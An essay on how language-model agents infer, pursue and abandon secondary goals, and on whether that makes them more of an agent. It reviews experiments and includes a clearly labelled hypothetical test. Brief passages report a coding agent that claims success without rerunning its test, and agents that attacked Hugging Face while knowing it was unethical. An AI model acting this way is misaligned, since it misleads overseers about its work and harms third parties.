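To find out what a model could achieve in the first task, they asked it to estimate the height of one block at a time and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which errors of that size affected which two blocks it chose. They used similar simulations for the other tasks.

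Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Accuracy also dropped, and the larger task's length didn't explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. If the remark reflected a real assessment, the model monitored its work but didn't use that assessment to control what it did next.

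GPT-4 and GPT-4o built given arrangements almost perfectly, but when they also had to choose the arrangement, they did no better than the other models. A model that was worse at building could therefore get a higher goal-directedness (GD) score. The ranking of models was roughly the same across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

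Measuring the blocks is a secondary goal in these tasks. The models nearly always recognised that they had to do it, but a common failure was stopping too soon. A high GD wouldn't be evidence of metacognition, though, because a model that measured every block ten times out of habit would also do well. Everitt and colleagues encountered this problem in a supplementary test that treated more measurements as a sign of goal-directedness. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which the test couldn't distinguish from persistence.

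The formula also depends on models making a full effort when each ability is tested alone. If a model is careless in those tests too, the experimenters will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues queried the eight models, which are now very old, in March and April 2025. They used no scaffold and left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses. We can learn little about current agents from these results, but the method would still work with them.

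### Mistakes that come from false beliefs

An agent that uses all its abilities can still make a bad decision if it is wrong about the situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) looked for such mistakes by examining a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their agent, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. It received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

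Arghal and colleagues first tested the agent's behaviour. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to collect a key before going on. It succeeded every time. The prompt explained what the key and door did, so this is weak evidence that the agent inferred the secondary goal unaided. They then removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose. The agent collected it in 17% of runs, so it wasn't fetching every key, but 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In a third maze with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association can affect the moves of an agent that mostly pursues the right goal.

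Next, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers meant to extract specific information from activations. The probes predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better of two probes was right about 70% of the time, and its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. It was less reliable about walls. They treated the resulting map as the model's belief about the grid.

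They then compared each move with the best move on the real grid and the best move on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, ranging from 37% in the most maze-like grids to 88% in fairly open ones. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore be sensible moves by an agent with an inaccurate map. Some of these matches will be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves.

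The probes also don't establish that the agent used the map, because a probe can find information that a model holds but doesn't act on. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them at a single layer, in the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect on the agent's choices. The choices changed only when the experimenters replaced activations across all layers at once, in certain other positions.

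The probes decoded information about the grid and the agent's planned moves, not an assessment of how well the agent was reasoning. The distinction between false beliefs and poor control still matters for metacognition. An agent that keeps repairing the collector after current prices arrive may not have noticed them, or it may have noticed them but failed to act on what it knew.

### Answering or delegating

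Tests of confidence come closer to what the agent knows about itself. Researchers who study metacognition in animals can't ask for a verbal report, so they let the animal decline difficult trials. An animal that declines the trials it would have got wrong seems to have some access to its own uncertainty. Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this approach for language models. (He is not the Ackerman who wrote *Meta-Reasoning* with Thompson.)

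In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the number the team gets right. Ackerman had already tested the model on all the questions, so he knew which ones it could answer. A model that monitors its confidence should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test.

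It could also delegate any question that looks hard. Ackerman therefore measured how well a model's earlier right and wrong answers predicted its choices, after controlling for visible features such as the question's topic, length and human-rated difficulty. On this measure, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest value across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. It was nearly 0.5 when he replaced whether the model had been right with how it had spread probability across the possible answers. Many models showed some sensitivity to their own uncertainty, and newer ones generally showed more, but this uncertainty influenced their choices only modestly.

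Surface cues often mattered as much or more, and nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with its teammate than either could have alone, and only on two of the four sets.

A model may also delegate badly because it misjudges the teammate or has a bias against delegating. Nearly all the models delegated more to better teammates, but some still tended not to delegate even when the teammate was always right. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary account of the same experiments, found similar patterns of over- and underconfidence when models could skip a question instead of delegating it. Misjudging the teammate is therefore unlikely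 to be the main cause of bad delegation.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered, but not the answer it gave. A message says that its answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid saying it. In comparison runs, the message said only that the model's response "was lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong. But only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that Ackerman couldn't attribute to random guessing, choosing implausible answers or adding noise. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

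An agent resuming a repair might need the same ability. If its log records that the first fix failed but not what the fix was, the agent would have to predict which fix it would normally try first and choose another.

These games still don't test goal management. Each question stands alone, so the model has no progress to monitor and no suspended work to resume. The model doesn't have to infer a secondary goal, and the prompt offers delegation as an option every time. Ackerman leaves persistent goals to future work. The models he tested date from February 2024 to August 2025, so current ones might do better. The games do provide some evidence that a language model can use an internal signal of confidence to choose an action, an ability an agent would need to judge its chances of completing a repair.

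### An illustrative test

The following test is hypothetical, and its results are invented. It combines the controls above to examine how an agent infers, pursues and interrupts a secondary goal in the same run.

The task is again the electricity report, and nobody mentions repairing the collector. The prompt contains no advice about abandoning goals, and the scaffold has no timer or separate controller. The experimenter first measures whether the agent starts a repair that the report needs. To check whether the agent repairs crashes out of habit, the experimenter adds some runs in which the crash affects only gas prices, which the report does not need.

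The second measurement is how well the agent pursues the repair. The experimenter compares its progress with what the same agent achieves when the repair is its whole task, as in Everitt and colleagues' formula.

After the agent has worked on a repair for ten minutes, a new file appears in a folder it regularly checks. In half the runs, the file contains current prices, which make the repair obsolete. In the other half, a file with the same name and size contains old prices. The repair is still useful and likely to succeed, so the agent should continue. Because a file appears in every run, an agent can't do well by stopping whenever it sees one.

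Suppose that two agents each complete 100 runs of each kind, having started the repair in all of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned an obsolete repair | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Abandoned a useful repair | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct decisions overall | 75% | 52.5% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 0.36 |

A test with only obsolete repairs would rank B first. But B abandons nearly every repair, useful or not. To measure how well an agent tells the two apart, psychologists use a statistic called d′ ("d prime"):

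d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of obsolete repairs that the agent abandoned, and F is the share of useful ones. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, and larger proportions become positive. For agent A,

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37,

and for agent B,

d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.90) = 1.645 − 1.282 = 0.36.

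An agent that abandoned both kinds of repair equally often would have a d′ of 0. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.19 for A and 0.27 for B. The difference between the agents is therefore fairly clear, but B's score could easily be due to chance.

A second statistic measures the tendency to abandon repairs of either kind:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A negative value means a tendency to abandon. A's value is −0.16 and B's is −1.46, so B's main problem is abandoning repairs too readily. B could still be more useful in some jobs. It makes 15 fewer errors than A on obsolete repairs and 60 more on useful ones, so it does less harm overall if continuing an obsolete repair is more than four times as harmful as abandoning a useful one.

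When agent A continues an obsolete repair, the experimenter should check whether it has opened the new file. If it hasn't, it may be acting sensibly on false beliefs. If it has opened the file and written that the prices are current, its failure is one of control.

Even a very high d′ in this test doesn't establish metacognition, because an agent can tell from facts about the world whether a repair is obsolete. The grid-world agent collected the key in every run with a door and in 17% of runs without one, which gives a d′ of about 3.5 after the usual small correction for a perfect score. To achieve this, the agent only needed to see whether there was a door.

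### Another agent's progress record

To test whether the agent uses information about itself, the experimenter has to change whose progress the agent reads about while keeping the collector, the value of the repair and the time left the same. In this part of the test, no new file appears, and the agent receives a record of two failed fixes. In half of the runs, the record is labelled as another agent's.

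The agent first completes some practice repairs and sees the other agent's results on similar ones. Suppose that, when a fault is fixable, each of its own attempts works half the time, while the other agent's attempts work only one time in ten. As in the earlier example, there is an 80% chance at the outset that this fault is fixable. If the agent made the two failed attempts itself, the chance falls to 50%. If the weaker agent made them, the chance is

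(0.8 × 0.9²) / (0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2) = 0.76.

With time for four more attempts, the agent's probability of completing the repair is about 47% after its own failures and 72% after the weaker agent's. If this is its last chance to switch, it should continue only if that probability is above 2/3, so it should abandon the repair in the first case and continue in the second. An agent that abandons it equally often in both cases is either using the record only as information about the fault or following a rule about the number of failures.

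A similar change of label made no reliable difference in the sunk-cost experiment, but those agents had little reason to treat the two cases differently, because a trail of irrelevant documents is a dead end no matter who followed it. In this test, the label matters because the two agents differ in skill.

An agent could pass this test by doing arithmetic on its practice results. It would still be assessing its own ability and using the assessment to decide what to do, but passing wouldn't show that it has privileged access, meaning information about its internal states that an outsider can't get. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) treats such access as one of two conditions for introspection. The other is second-order computation, in which a model monitors the process behind a decision instead of recalling a stored fact about itself.

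A model's accurate report about itself may meet neither condition. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes research on whether a model can identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Models sometimes could, but they seemed to judge from the style of the text they had just written. A different model given the same prompt and text was just as accurate.

The illustrative test needs a similar comparison, in which an outside model reads the agent's complete record and predicts whether the agent's repair will succeed. If the agent's own decisions to continue or stop predicted success no better than the outside model did, the agent would have shown no privileged access. Earlier results make this outcome plausible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict both their own behaviour and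 each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the argument that models predict themselves well only because they resemble themselves, just as they predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. The outside models should therefore include models closely related to the agent's, but not a fresh copy of the same model. Given the same context, a copy would largely repeat the agent's own computation.

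*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate behaviour alone often can't establish introspection and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism. For the repair, they could look for an internal signal of expected success, change it, and see whether that changes when the agent stops. The grid-world study suggests that such a signal could be easier to find than to change in a way that affects behaviour.

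Metacognition, however, doesn't require privileged access. A student who skips a hard exam question because they have failed similar ones is using evidence that their teacher also has. An agent that responds correctly depending on whether a record is its own or another agent's would provide reasonable evidence of metacognition, even if an outside model could match its predictions. Claims about introspection need a stronger test, in which the agent's predictions must be better than the outside model's.

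### How close published tests come

No published test seems to score inferring, pursuing and interrupting a secondary goal in the same run, though a recent or little-known one may exist. The closest candidates each cover only part of this. ARC-AGI-3 requires agents to infer and pursue goals, but nothing makes those goals obsolete partway through. InterruptBench changes a task during the run, but the user states the change. The grid-world study varies whether a secondary goal is useful, but it explains the key in advance and never removes the door while the agent is going to get the key. *MIRROR* links self-knowledge to action but doesn't ask agents to manage a goal they inferred. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), which tests agents on stacking blocks, leaves runtime errors and changing goals to future work.

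Upreti and colleagues compared a wider range of tests and found none that separately scores all five of their criteria, which include adaptive interaction and metacognitive monitoring. They describe their ratings as illustrative, and the criteria don't correspond exactly to the three stages here. They also give an example in which a single final score records only a failure, although the agent made several different mistakes. A coding agent edits a file to fix a failing test, undoes its own correction while responding to a second error, and then reports success without running the test again.

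Researchers could adapt existing benchmarks instead of building new ones, running each task once unchanged and once with each controlled change. For example, InterruptBench's web tasks could include a broken search tool that the agent has to work around, and the missing information could appear on another page in half of the runs. Adding another agent's record would then test whether the agent's decision to keep going depends on its own ability.

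## Whether managing secondary goals makes a system more of an agent

An agent that starts a repair only when the report needs it, works on it competently and stops once the prices arrive is more useful than one that can't. Some theories imply that it is also more of an agent. The argument has three premises:

1. Agency comes in degrees.
2. The more flexibly a system can direct its behaviour toward goals, the more agency it has.
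3. Inferring, pursuing and interrupting secondary goals is a form of this flexibility.

If all three premises are true, a system that can manage secondary goals has more agency than an otherwise similar system that can't. None of them is about metacognition. An agent that drops the repair because a colleague has emailed the prices is being flexible even if it never assesses its own progress, so the argument could apply to a system with no metacognition.

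### Testing the premises on four systems

The following four systems all got their goals from somebody else. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C. A fixed-script planner plans every step of a task before it starts, then carries out the steps whatever happens. A language-model agent writes the electricity report while a separate controller decides whether it should continue. An office assistant writes the same report on a manager's orders.

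| | Thermostat | Fixed-script planner | Language-model agent with controller | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to disturbances | Yes, by switching the heating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Infers secondary goals | No | Only before it starts | Yes | Yes |
| Interrupts secondary goals | No | No | Yes, when the controller decides | Yes |
| Can reject the primary goal | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |

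The thermostat and the planner cast doubt on the first premise. The thermostat turns the heating back on when somebody opens a window, but it has no secondary goals. The planner can infer that it needs prices for the report and a working collector to get them, but if the collector crashes halfway through, the planner goes on to the next step. Each can do something the other can't, so there may be no answer to which has more agency.

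Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* accepts this. He describes a system's agency as a position in a space with five dimensions, and doesn't assume that any two systems can be ranked by how much agency they have. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use four dimensions and grade each from 0 to 5. Two of them are efficacy, which is how much a system can affect its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it can handle. They rate four systems as follows.

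| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose one system ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude then ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. Neither Claude nor the car ranks above the other, because the car is more autonomous and effective but less general. The first premise is therefore true only of some pairs of systems. That is enough for the argument, because it compares systems that differ only in how well they manage secondary goals.

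The second premise concerns flexibility in pursuing goals, since a program that acted at random would behave differently every time without gaining any agency. The premise also has to cover what a system can do, not just what it does. If the manager orders the assistant to follow a checklist to the letter, the assistant may behave exactly like the fixed-script planner, but it could still notice if the checklist made no sense.

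A critic might say that the second premise confuses agency with competence. A quick-witted assistant gets around obstacles that would defeat a slower colleague. That makes the assistant better at the job, but few people would call them more of an agent. A supporter can reply that comparing degrees of agency is uninformative for two office workers but informative for a worker and a thermostat. That seems right, though it makes the premise partly a decision about how to use the word "agent". Dung defends his dimensions in a similar way, arguing that researchers use agency to explain several different things and that no single property would serve for all of them.

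The third premise is true only of a system that manages its goals well. Agent B in the invented test abandoned nearly every repair, useful or not, so it was barely more flexible than the planner. The language-model agent has all three abilities if the controller counts as part of it. The assistant has them too, and can also consider whether the report is worth writing, an ability the premise doesn't cover.

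### Where three accounts place goal management

Dung's five dimensions of agency are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Secondary goals belong mainly to planning. To plan, a system has to be sensitive to instrumental value, such as the value of a working collector for producing the report. Following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, Dung adds that the system must have learned at least some of these connections between means and ends. This requirement excludes a script in which a programmer had written "if the collector crashes, repair it", and includes a system trained by reinforcement learning, because the training favours actions that earn no immediate reward but lead to larger rewards later.

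Interrupting a goal fits better under goal-directedness. In Dung's more demanding version of this dimension, a system represents the value of different outcomes and how its actions lead to them, then chooses the action with the highest expected value. An agent does this if it compares 90q with 60 before deciding whether to continue a repair. A system with habitual control instead learns the values of the actions themselves. It might stop after three failures because doing so has usually worked well. Both agents could stop at the same moment, but if the old dataset turned out to be corrupt, only the first would immediately recognize that it no longer had a reason to switch.

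Metacognition matters most for intentionality, the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could qualify in other ways. An agent that concludes "my fixes aren't working" has assessed only its performance. To reflect on its reasons, it would have to consider, for example, whether slightly fresher prices justify 20 minutes of work, and be able to change course because of the answer.

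Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include secondary goals directly in their grades of goal complexity. The examples here come from the electricity report.

| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | A stored table of prices |
| 1 | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Loading a named file |
| 2 | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Running a ten-step script |
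| 3 | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Repairing the collector, then writing the report |
| 4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Suspending the repair to save the draft, then resuming it |
| 5 | Does all of this, creates its own goal structures without limit and interprets vague objectives | Working out what the user's department needs to know and arranging to supply it |

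Suspending and resuming a goal fits grade 4 well. The scale includes no mention of abandoning a goal, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do expect advanced agents to adapt their strategies when circumstances change. An agent might therefore reach grade 4 by managing many subgoals and still spend an hour on one it has no hope of achieving.

The grades are also judgements, and nobody has yet developed a reliable measure for them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3, for example, while noting that it lacked the kind of reasoning that can break complex requests into subtasks. Their aim is to help regulators match oversight to a system's properties, and they don't require an agent to have anything like human mental states.

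The psychologist Michael Tomasello arrives at a comparable ordering from the behaviour of animals. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he uses living species as models of ancient ones. Goal-directed agents, such as lizards, pursue a goal, attend to the results and can hold back an action. Intentional agents, such as squirrels, compare possible actions before choosing one and control how they carry it out. Rational agents, such as great apes, have a further level that monitors and controls this decision-making. (Humans add norms that they share with one another.)

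In Tomasello's sequence, an intentional agent can choose between a repair and an old dataset, but it takes a rational agent to notice that its way of choosing is going wrong. His account therefore separates good goal management from metacognition more clearly than the other two do. However, it describes how agency evolved in animals, and a language model needn't acquire these abilities in the same order. For example, a model may write fluently about its reasons for a decision before it can reliably stick to that decision.

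### The user chose the primary goal

It seems odd to call a system more of an agent for finding better ways to do what somebody else wants. Researchers disagree about whether an agent must have goals of its own. Of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, one requires an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", while another requires only that it meet its "design objectives".

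The example of the office assistant is a good reply to the strongest version of this objection. The assistant is plainly an agent while working toward a goal that the manager chose. Agents don't have to choose their most basic goals either. Dung counts cats as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences and behave in ways that nobody planned, even though they didn't choose to need food.

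However, the assistant also has other goals, such as keeping the job and getting home on time. These explain why the assistant adopted the manager's goal and could lead the assistant to refuse it. A language-model agent may refuse some tasks too, but it usually has no comparable goals outside its work. The objection therefore limits the conclusion without refuting it. An agent that infers the need for a repair nobody mentioned has some autonomy over how it does the work, and could plan very well, even if it has little control over the work's purpose.

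This limit may be a good thing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard full autonomy as undesirable because the people responsible for a system would lose control of it. They make an exception if developers have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities and aligned it robustly.

### The scaffold does the work

A language-model agent may depend on a file that stores its goals, a timer that triggers it to reconsider them, and a controller that determines when to stop. If these components manage the goals, the model itself may have gained no agency.

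Whether the objection holds depends on which system it is about. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have very different profiles in different scaffolds, and that adding memory raises goal complexity because the agent can then carry out long-term plans. The model and the whole agent can have different degrees of agency, much as a soldier and an army can. If an officer makes every decision to advance or retreat, the army manages its goals flexibly even though its soldiers only follow orders.

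Whether a system is more of an agent also depends on what the scaffold contributes. A person with severe memory loss who relies on written notes still decides what to do with them. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he lost to amnesia. A plan file plays a similar role for a language-model agent. But if a timer ends every repair after 15 minutes, the person who set the timer made the decision. A controller that reads the crash log and judges the repair is somewhere in between, because a person designed its procedure but the system makes the judgement.

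In this argument, "system" must refer to the same thing throughout. If the controller makes the whole agent more flexible, then the whole agent has more agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not settle when a change of scaffold turns one agent into another.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the second premise ranks systems by a property that depends partly on who describes them.

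They use the example of a mouse in a maze. An observer who sees the mouse approach a piece of cheese may conclude that its goal is to eat cheese. But the mouse might want this particular piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. If a goal is a set of conditions S = {p₁, …, pₙ}, the observer has to distinguish S from S′ = {p₁, …, pₙ₊₁}, which has one more condition. Similarly, an agent repairing the collector might have the goal "the collector works", "the collector works by minute 35" or "the report has prices".

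Measures that compare an agent's choices with the best possible ones also have problems in other versions of the maze. If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every route ends in the same place. With two mice that react to each other, the calculations soon become too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They acknowledge that controlling for an agent's abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could resolve some of the odd cases.

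A quantity can exist even if no one can calculate it, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept. Experimenters can also narrow down a goal by changing the situation, as the colleague's email does for the repair. No finite number of tests will exclude every alternative, but that is also true of tests on people. Dung holds that a system has goals in the minimal sense if attributing them helps someone predict, understand or control its behaviour. He thinks these goals don't depend on an observer, because the patterns in the behaviour exist whether or not anyone notices them.

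The objection is most serious for interruption. If an agent continues an obsolete repair, an observer who thinks its goal is to deliver the report will see failure, while one who thinks its goal is a working collector will see admirable persistence. Assigning a task solves part of this problem, because an experimenter can score the agent against the assignment. Observers who disagree about two agents' goals can still agree about which one serves the assignment more flexibly. The argument works if "goals" in the second premise means goals that somebody has specified, but it is weaker as a claim about what the systems themselves want.

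### Whether an agent has to maintain itself

Barandiaran and Almendros reject the second premise altogether. In their view, a system must meet three conditions to be an agent, and flexibility in pursuing assigned goals can't replace them:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- **Normativity.** What the system needs in order to keep going determines what is good or bad for it.
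- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its actions, regulating its interaction with the environment according to its own norms.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and the membrane around them, sugar is good for it because it needs nutrients, and it moves itself toward higher concentrations. A nurse's care serves a hospital patient's needs, but the patient isn't the source of the care and so isn't acting.

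According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the first two conditions because people maintain it, its training objective came from outside, and it doesn't risk falling apart if it performs badly. It partly fails the third because it acts only in response to a prompt. Memory, planning and tools help with the third condition, because the model's earlier output can then shape what it does next, but not with the first two. On this account, a language-model agent could manage its secondary goals perfectly and still not be an agent. Of the four test cases, only the office assistant would qualify.

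Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that ChatGPT couldn't recognise failure unless somebody prompted it, but GPT-6 Astra has since written a program to check its own predictions in a maze game. Their main point holds, because the game still determined what counted as winning.

A better reply is that self-maintenance explains why a creature has goals of its own, but acting on a goal requires something else. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models can easily count as agents under theories that define the mind by how it processes information. They also accept that a self-sustaining network of habits can be the basis for agency, so the self-maintenance they require needn't be metabolic. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, builds a library of skills that affects what it can do later. This is a small step toward sustaining its own way of behaving, although nothing is at stake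 for Voyager if it loses the library.

Managing secondary goals makes a language model more of an agent only if flexible pursuit of a goal is enough for agency. If agency requires self-maintenance, managing goals makes the model a more capable automaton. People who hold these two views can agree about everything a system does, so more experiments on goal management won't settle their disagreement.

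### Adapting to changes in one's own limits

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a different test of a demanding kind of agency. A system with this kind of agency is committed to a norm, such as telling the truth or obeying traffic laws, so that people could hold it responsible for a violation. This is a stronger notion of commitment than the one that keeps an agent working on a repair. According to Fleig-Goldstein, a system is committed to a norm in this sense if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity", the ability to keep doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change.

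To state this more exactly, let K be the system's limits, such as its memory and speed, and let S(K) be the strategies possible within them. Given a goal and an environment, R(s) is how well strategy s performs. The system is doing as well as it can if it uses

s* = the strategy in S(K) with the highest R(s).

When its limits change from K to K′, a meta-reflective system switches to the best strategy in S(K′), whether the new limits are tighter or looser. Suppose the agent repairing the collector loses half its context window. Its best strategy may have been to keep the whole crash log in context, but now it should summarise the log in a file. If the window later doubles, it may do better to reread the full log. An agent that keeps working from its summary, and so overlooks the missing library, has failed to adapt.

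A commitment is absolute if the system adapts to every such change, and bounded if it adapts only to some. One commitment is stronger than another if the changes that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. For example, Fleig-Goldstein considers a vegan who eats meat only when starving on a desert island more committed than one who eats it when very hungry or out of politeness. But he has no general way to rank a vegan who eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else against one who eats it only to avoid awkwardness, so commitments, like agency profiles, are only partially ordered.

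He finds weak commitments of this kind in language models. GPT-3 accepted a user's false claim that 3 + 3 = 7, while GPT-4 kept to the right answer. He interprets GPT-4's behaviour as a bounded commitment to norms of rationality. His example of a failure is image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another elephant.

This capacity differs from goal management because it concerns changes in the system's own limits. An agent might drop every obsolete repair on time but fail when its context window shrinks, and a chess program might choose the best search method for any amount of memory without ever interrupting a secondary goal. In practice the two overlap, because Fleig-Goldstein counts any physical fact about a system, including the text in a model's context window, as a possible limit if it impedes performance. An email that adds the missing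 prices to that text removes a limit in this broad sense, so responding well to it could also count as meta-reflection.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that the capacity is necessary because a system that gives up as soon as conditions change has only a flimsy aspiration. This is plausible if the requirement is modest. But "doing as well as possible" is a demanding requirement, and a person can be sincerely committed to a norm while adapting rather badly.

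The claim that the capacity is sufficient is harder to accept. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system which persists through difficulties and improves whenever it can is doing what commitment requires. He accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting bread if it kept toasting when unplugged and ordered bread when it ran out. If pressed, he would allow that a stream, which finds a new way downhill when blocked, has a weak commitment. But he also writes that meta-reflection becomes what people recognise as genuine commitment when it is "in the psychological domain". This seems to add a second requirement, because if a stream lacks genuine commitment because it has no psychology, then meta-reflection alone isn't sufficient.

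The account also makes it hard to distinguish respecting a norm from finding it useful. Fleig-Goldstein considers a machine that recycles only to gain people's trust so that it can mislead them later. He says the machine has a bounded commitment to recycling, as a subgoal of its commitment to deceive. By the same reasoning, an agent that adapts its repair to every change in its memory has a normative commitment to the repair, even though it will drop the repair as soon as the prices arrive. But being committed to a norm ordinarily means giving it weight even when following it is no longer useful. To test for that, an experimenter would have to change the payoff of recycling, which isn't obviously a change in the machine's limits.

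Fleig-Goldstein says that observing meta-reflection in a system logically entails that the system has a commitment, so no later evidence can overturn that conclusion. The entailment holds only if meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, which is the claim in dispute. His test is still a good measure of how robustly a system pursues a goal, and it could reveal a weakness that tests of goal management miss. But it doesn't establish that the system accepts the goal as a standard for judging its own conduct.

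### Robust agency and moral status

If managing secondary goals gives a system more agency, it may also seem to give people some obligation to consider the system's interests. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) discuss this possible link in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argue for a realistic possibility that by about 2035 some AI systems will be moral patients, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake.

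One route to this status is consciousness, and another is what Long and colleagues call "robust agency". They describe three levels of it, each of which includes the one before:

- **Intentional agency** is the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions.
- **Reflective agency** adds the ability to form attitudes about one's own beliefs, desires and intentions, and so to endorse or reject them.
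- **Rational agency** adds the ability to judge whether those attitudes and one's actions are justified, and to adopt principles for conduct.

Each level could matter morally for a different reason. On one theory of welfare, a being's life goes better when its desires are satisfied and worse when they are frustrated, even if it never experiences the difference, so a being with desires could have interests without being conscious. Reflection lets a being make some desires its own by endorsing them, and gives it new interests, such as an interest in how others relate to it. A being that can act on principles may be able to make agreements with others, and in the Kantian tradition, rational beings are also owed respect because they are rational.

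Long and colleagues say that language-model agents can generate subgoals and that some can reflect on their own thoughts. They treat these abilities as steps toward robust agency but don't claim that the agents have it. They acknowledge that basing moral patienthood on agency is more controversial than basing it on consciousness, because many philosophers think moral patienthood requires consciousness.

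The structure of their argument shows how little goal management can settle. For a system to be a moral patient by this route, robust agency must be enough for moral patienthood, certain computational features must be enough for robust agency, and the system must have those features. If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

P(agency suffices) × P(features suffice) × P(system has the features).

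Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first claim a probability of 0.3, the second 0.5 and the third 0.4, for a combined probability of 6%. If perfect goal management convinced this person that the system had every relevant feature, the third probability would rise to 1 and the combined probability to 15%. Long and colleagues would regard either figure as high enough to justify precautions. But no test of goal management can raise the combined probability further, because the other two claims concern ethics and the nature of agency.

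It is also unclear whether an agent desires what it pursues. If a colleague's email makes the repair pointless, the agent stops without getting the collector to work. Even if frustrated desires are harmful, stopping probably doesn't harm the agent, because it wanted the collector only for the report. Only failing at something it wanted for its own sake could harm it, and it may not want even its assigned primary goal in that way. A thermostat in a freezing room also fails to reach its target, and few people think it is worse off.

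Metacognition contributes somewhat more to agency than goal management does, because an agent that can represent its own mental states is closer to reflective agency, the capacity to endorse or reject one's own desires. But an agent that can estimate the chance that a repair will work is still far from having that capacity.

### Moral and legal agency

Long and colleagues distinguish moral agents, which can have duties to others, from moral patients, to which others can have duties. An infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. People call it bad when a hurricane kills someone, and both bad and wrong when a person does so knowingly and willingly.

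Managing secondary goals well isn't enough for moral agency, because an agent can do so in pursuit of any goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adapted to one obstacle after another, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical. Being able to state that an action is wrong may be necessary for moral responsibility, but it isn't clearly sufficient if the judgement doesn't affect what the system does.

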